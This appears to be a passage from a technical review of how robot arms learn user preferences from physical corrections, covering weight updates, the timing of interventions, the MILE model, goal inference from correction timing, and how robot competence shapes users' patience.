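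The methods differ more clearly in their time scales. The linear rule needs one push and one subtraction, and the arm responds as soon as the planner has finished. Confidence weighting adds a small optimisation for each feature. In the user study by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, planning took so long that the robot ignored new force readings until each update was complete. If planning takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, this usefully limits a one-second push to at most ten updates instead of a hundred.

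Mehta and Losey's robot retrains its networks after every input and uses the result on its next attempt, so its plan does not change while a person is still pushing a mug down. Teaching a task took about ten minutes in total, which is fast for a robot that starts with no features. Training on many people beforehand could shorten the process. Wang and Fitzgerald's network for inferring people's goals also worked for participants who were not in its training data, though it learned from hundreds of recorded corrections.

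As a compromise, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot use its simple feature list until confidence is low for every setting of the weights, and only then switch to a richer model that needs more data. The robot would respond immediately to ordinary corrections and more slowly to unexpected ones. After the switch, however, low confidence would be a much less reliable warning, because a network flexible enough to learn any preference can also fit an accidental push.

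## What the timing of a correction adds

A person who finds the robot too slow can't teach it to speed up by pushing it, even if a feature is added to the reward, because the deformation discards this preference before the weight update can use it. The update also ignores when the person pushed and how long they had left the arm alone before that, although both are evidence of what they want.

### Asking for a faster robot

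Losey and O'Malley assume that the overall timing of the planned path is correct, so their deformations never change its total duration. The shorter formula for reward learning keeps this restriction. Suppose the arm in the five-waypoint example also travels sideways at a steady 10 centimetres per second for six seconds. Halfway along, a person who wants it to go faster pushes it 12 centimetres further in its direction of travel. Deforming the path with the velocity norm moves the five waypoints forward by 4, 8, 12, 8 and 4 centimetres. On the deformed path, ξ_H, the arm travels at 14 centimetres per second for the first three seconds and 6 for the last three. The first three seconds have already passed, so ξ_H slows the arm for the rest of the motion even though the person wanted more speed.

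The robot learns only from ξ_H, although it never follows that path. The height total is the same as before. The sum of squared sideways steps rises from 0.06 to 0.0696, so a robot learning this weight would conclude that the person minds long steps slightly less. Its best plan would still be six equal steps. A feature for duration would have the same total on both paths, so its weight would never change.

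A designer could add faster and slower versions of the plan to the choice set, but would then need a grounding that maps each push to one of them. A forward push might mean "hurry up from now on" or only "get past this spot". Losey and colleagues list this problem among their limitations, writing that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory and that it may be necessary to return from trajectories to policies.

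A policy assigns an action to every state and doesn't have to fix the arrival time. The researchers' original model of the force could already account for impatience, because its state includes the joint velocities. If every second reduces the reward, a torque that speeds up the arm has a high Q, and an impatient person is likely to apply it. But Q is slow to calculate, which is why the researchers switched to trajectories.

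### What the update does with silence

When nobody touches the arm, ξ_H equals ξ_R, so the feature difference is zero and the shortened likelihood is 1 for every setting of the weights. The robot therefore learns nothing from the absence of a correction.

In the fuller choice model, however, leaving the arm alone is good evidence against a strong preference about height. The earlier example had a level path at 80 centimetres and five possible pushes, one of which had a depth of zero. The probability of choosing that option is 0.36 if height doesn't matter, 0.07 if its weight is −1 and 0.0002 if its weight is −3. But if the robot counted every hundredth of a second as a new decision, it would greatly overstate this evidence, and one second without a push would make it practically certain that height doesn't matter.

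The timing of a push is also informative. In most of their simulations, Losey and colleagues have the simulated person step in once the robot's position error exceeds a fixed limit, but the weight update does not use this rule. Suppose the true weight of mean height is −0.5, so the person wants the level path to be 12.5, 20 and 22.5 centimetres lower at the first three waypoints. They tolerate errors of up to 15 centimetres, so they let the first waypoint pass and push at the second. A robot programmed with the limit could infer from the timing alone that the weight lies between −0.6 and −0.375.

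### Modelling the decision to step in

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, used both kinds of evidence to constrain a robot's estimates of value: behaviour that people leave alone is presumably acceptable, and behaviour that they interrupt is not. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, added a model of why people interrupt. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and only if they expect the robot to hit it. For a given action that the person has in mind, the model is

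P(step in) = F(Q_person − Q_robot − c)

Q_person is the value of that action, Q_robot is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. F is the cumulative normal distribution. If c is 1 and the person expects the robot to do as well as they would, they step in with probability 0.16. If their own action is better by 2, the probability is 0.84. The probability depends on the person's expectation because they have to decide before they see the robot's next move.

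The robot isn't given either value. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, under which a difference in value equals a difference in log-probability. This lets them write the model in terms of policies and train two neural networks together, one for what the robot should do and one for what the person expects it to do. The training also uses every moment when the person does not correct the robot.

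They tested this on a six-joint arm that had to push an octagonal block through a tight hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 recorded movements, could not do the task. A person supervised it with a game controller, and after four rounds of three attempts each it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The competing methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, who were in control roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the time, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds did.

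The method learns a policy rather than a set of weights. The robot retrains only between rounds, so the person feels no change while correcting it. The researchers also set c by hand for every task. They name two further weaknesses. The model uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and it assumes that people predict the robot's behavior accurately.

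### Inferring the goal from the moment of contact

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also looks at the history of the movement. Using the large collection of shape-placing corrections described earlier, the researchers trained a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to predict when a person would first correct a movement if the shape belonged at a given goal. The network takes seven features of the motion as input, including how directly the arm is heading for the goal, how efficient its path has been, and how closely it follows the smooth motion a person might expect.

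By Bayes' rule, if all goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a goal is proportional to the probability that someone who wanted it would have stepped in at that moment. The researchers combined this with a spatial estimate, which predicts where the person will let go of the gripper from where they take hold of it and the initial velocity of their hand.

Combining timing and position located the goal better than either alone for corrections that began in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the movement. When the researchers included the latest corrections, the combination did worse than position alone, because people who step in at the last moment usually take hold of the gripper close to the goal. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, since by then they had physically shown the robot where to go. Timing therefore helps at the beginning of a correction, when an online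 learner needs the information.

However, most corrections came too late to give the robot that chance. Only 876 of the 3,585 began in the first 90 per cent of the movement, so about three quarters left the robot less than a tenth of its path to improve. The task probably explains much of this, because a person can't be sure that a shape will miss its hole until the arm is near the hole, but can see almost at once that a mug is too high.

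The seven features together predicted the corrections better than efficiency alone, which the researchers used to represent the usual Boltzmann model. People seem to step in for reasons that a reward for efficient paths doesn't capture. Surprisingly, removing the distance to the goal mostly improved the predictions.

### A steady fall or a peak and a drop

In a later paper, Wang and Fitzgerald turned the stretch before a correction into preferences. Their comparisons of the corrected path with the plan, described earlier, use what happens after the person steps in. For the time before, they tested two hypotheses:

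- The value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person has had enough. Each moment is then better than the next one.
- The value rises while the robot seems to be making progress, reaches a peak and then drops until the person steps in. The robot can't observe the peak, so the program alternates between guessing where it was and refitting the value function.

Each hypothesis gives a long list of pairs in which one moment should score higher than another. The researchers compared only neighbouring moments in one version and any two moments on the same slope in the other. They trained a small neural network on the pairs, then tested how well it could infer the goal and forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in. They measured goal inference as before, by the divergence from a distribution around the true goal.

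| Source of the preferences | Error in the goal | Error in the forecast (s) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole path against whole plan | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| After: 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Before: steady fall, neighbouring moments | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before: steady fall, all pairs | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| Before: peak and drop, neighbouring moments | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| Before: peak and drop, all pairs | 0.50 | 1.20 |

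The simpler hypothesis did better in both tests. The steady fall locates the goal surprisingly well, given that it uses only the correction's start time. The researchers then trained one network on the steady fall and another on the matched points, and used them together. The pair had the lowest error for the goal and the second lowest for the forecast, but it did not differ significantly from the steady fall alone in either test.

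For comparison, they adapted an existing method, MILE, by replacing its two policies with two value functions. The pair of networks beat this adapted version on both tests (p < 0.001), and the adapted version located goals significantly less well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training. These results are little evidence of how well the original MILE works, because it was built to improve a policy and they did not test it in that role.

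The forecasts are also less useful to a robot than they look. The test includes only movements that ended in a correction, so the network never has to predict whether one will happen. The network is given the true goal too, and a robot that already knew the goal would have little need to forecast the correction.

None of this helps the impatient person from the beginning of the section. Wang and Fitzgerald resample the correction and the plan to 30 points each before comparing them, which discards how long each took. Their method uses when people act, but it does not learn how fast they want the robot to move.

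### People expect more of a good robot

A model of when people step in has to assume how patient they are, and their patience depends on the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* shows this by comparing the poor and good robots described earlier, which would have succeeded in 25 and 75 per cent of their trials. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. One group saw predictable motion, which takes the short, efficient path. Another saw legible motion, which exaggerates its direction early so that an observer can tell sooner which goal the arm is heading for. A third group saw misleading motion.

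| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |

People stopped the good robot at the first sign of trouble but waited longer to stop the poor one. As with the missed and unnecessary corrections, this was the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The timing analysis treats every trial as independent, which the researchers acknowledge may overstate their certainty. The results in the first two rows don't have this problem. Legibility made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether the robot would fail.

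A likelihood that treats people as the same throughout will therefore misread them. According to the first two rows, a correction is about 44 times as likely when the poor robot is failing as when it is succeeding, but only 10 times as likely for the good robot. Silence changes in the other direction. It is about 9 times as likely during a success as during a failure for the poor robot, and 32 times for the good one. If one robot improved from the first level to the second, its user's pushes would become weaker evidence of a mistake and their silence stronger evidence of success. (Nobody in the study watched a robot improve, so this is a guess from two separate groups.)

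The paper gives the opposite advice, to trust silence less when the robot is good, because failures made up 7.1 per cent of the uncorrected trials for the good robot and 4.1 per cent for the poor one. Those figures don't fit the others. The poor robot was due to fail 48 of its 64 trials. People missed 11.3 per cent of these failures, or about 5, and left nearly all of its 16 successes alone. Failures should then make up about a quarter of its uncorrected trials, and the same calculation gives about 1 per cent for the good robot. The first two rows also imply about 1,900 corrections in total, close to the 1,950 that the researchers collected, so the advice is probably mistaken.

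Changes in patience also cause errors in the calculation with the 15-centimetre limit. The next table shows the weight a robot would infer if it always assumed that limit. The person's true weight is −0.5 in every row.

| Error the person really tolerates (cm) | First push at waypoint | Weight the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Below −0.6 |
| 15 | 2 | Between −0.6 and −0.375 |
| 20 | 3 | Between −0.375 and −0.333 |

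People seem to care more about height than they really do if they expect a lot of the robot, and less if they have given up on it. The effort penalty λ may also vary, because the link between effort and precision was significantly weaker when a poor robot used legible motion than when it used predictable motion (p = 0.0075).

### Using timing inside the weight update

If a robot keeps only a MAP estimate, adding the likelihood of silence to the update whenever the person makes no correction leaves the estimate unchanged. In the five-waypoint example, a person with weight θ loses 0.175(θ − θ̂)² by accepting the plan made for the robot's estimate, θ̂. This loss is zero when θ = θ̂, because the plan is optimal for that weight, so silence is most likely there and the estimate does not move.

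A long period without corrections should make the robot more certain of its learned feature weights. In practice, this means using a smaller step size after such a period, which requires tracking uncertainty. The original method doesn't do this.

It could also limit the overshoot described earlier, in which ten updates from the same push took the weight to −5.4. Someone with that weight would have wanted the mug more than a metre lower at the first waypoint and would probably not have let it pass without pushing. A robot that kept track of the period without pushes could rule out such weights. With a tolerance of 15 centimetres, the weight would stop at −0.6.

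The tolerance is the difficult part. The adapted version of MILE learns its threshold from data, which suggests that a robot could start with an average value and adjust it for each user. The robot would have to keep adjusting this value as its own performance improved, and it would have to allow for reaction time. If someone takes half a second to respond, a controller running at 100 steps a second records 50 steps without a correction after they have decided to push.

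The data for building such a model come from simpler situations. The two 2026 studies use only the first correction in each movement of an arm following preset waypoints. Wang and Fitzgerald also treat the robot as paused once the person steps in, which clearly separates the motion before the correction from what follows. When a robot replans while someone is pushing it, that separation is less clear, and a second push may respond to the new plan rather than the original mistake.

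Their values also come from offline training with known goals and depend on a neural network. With a weighted sum of features instead, the steady fall gave an error of 2.10 for the goal, and the peak and drop gave 2.57. Spreading the probability evenly over the search area would give about 2.8. Timing would therefore help the linear update little with these features, although features such as the height of a mug might do better.

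Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that learns a policy in real time from interventions and demonstrations, without a reward or pretraining. It is harder to tell whether a lack of corrections means anything. A person may leave the robot alone because they are satisfied with it or because they have turned away to answer the phone, so the robot would need some sign that someone is watching before it counted a period without corrections as approval.
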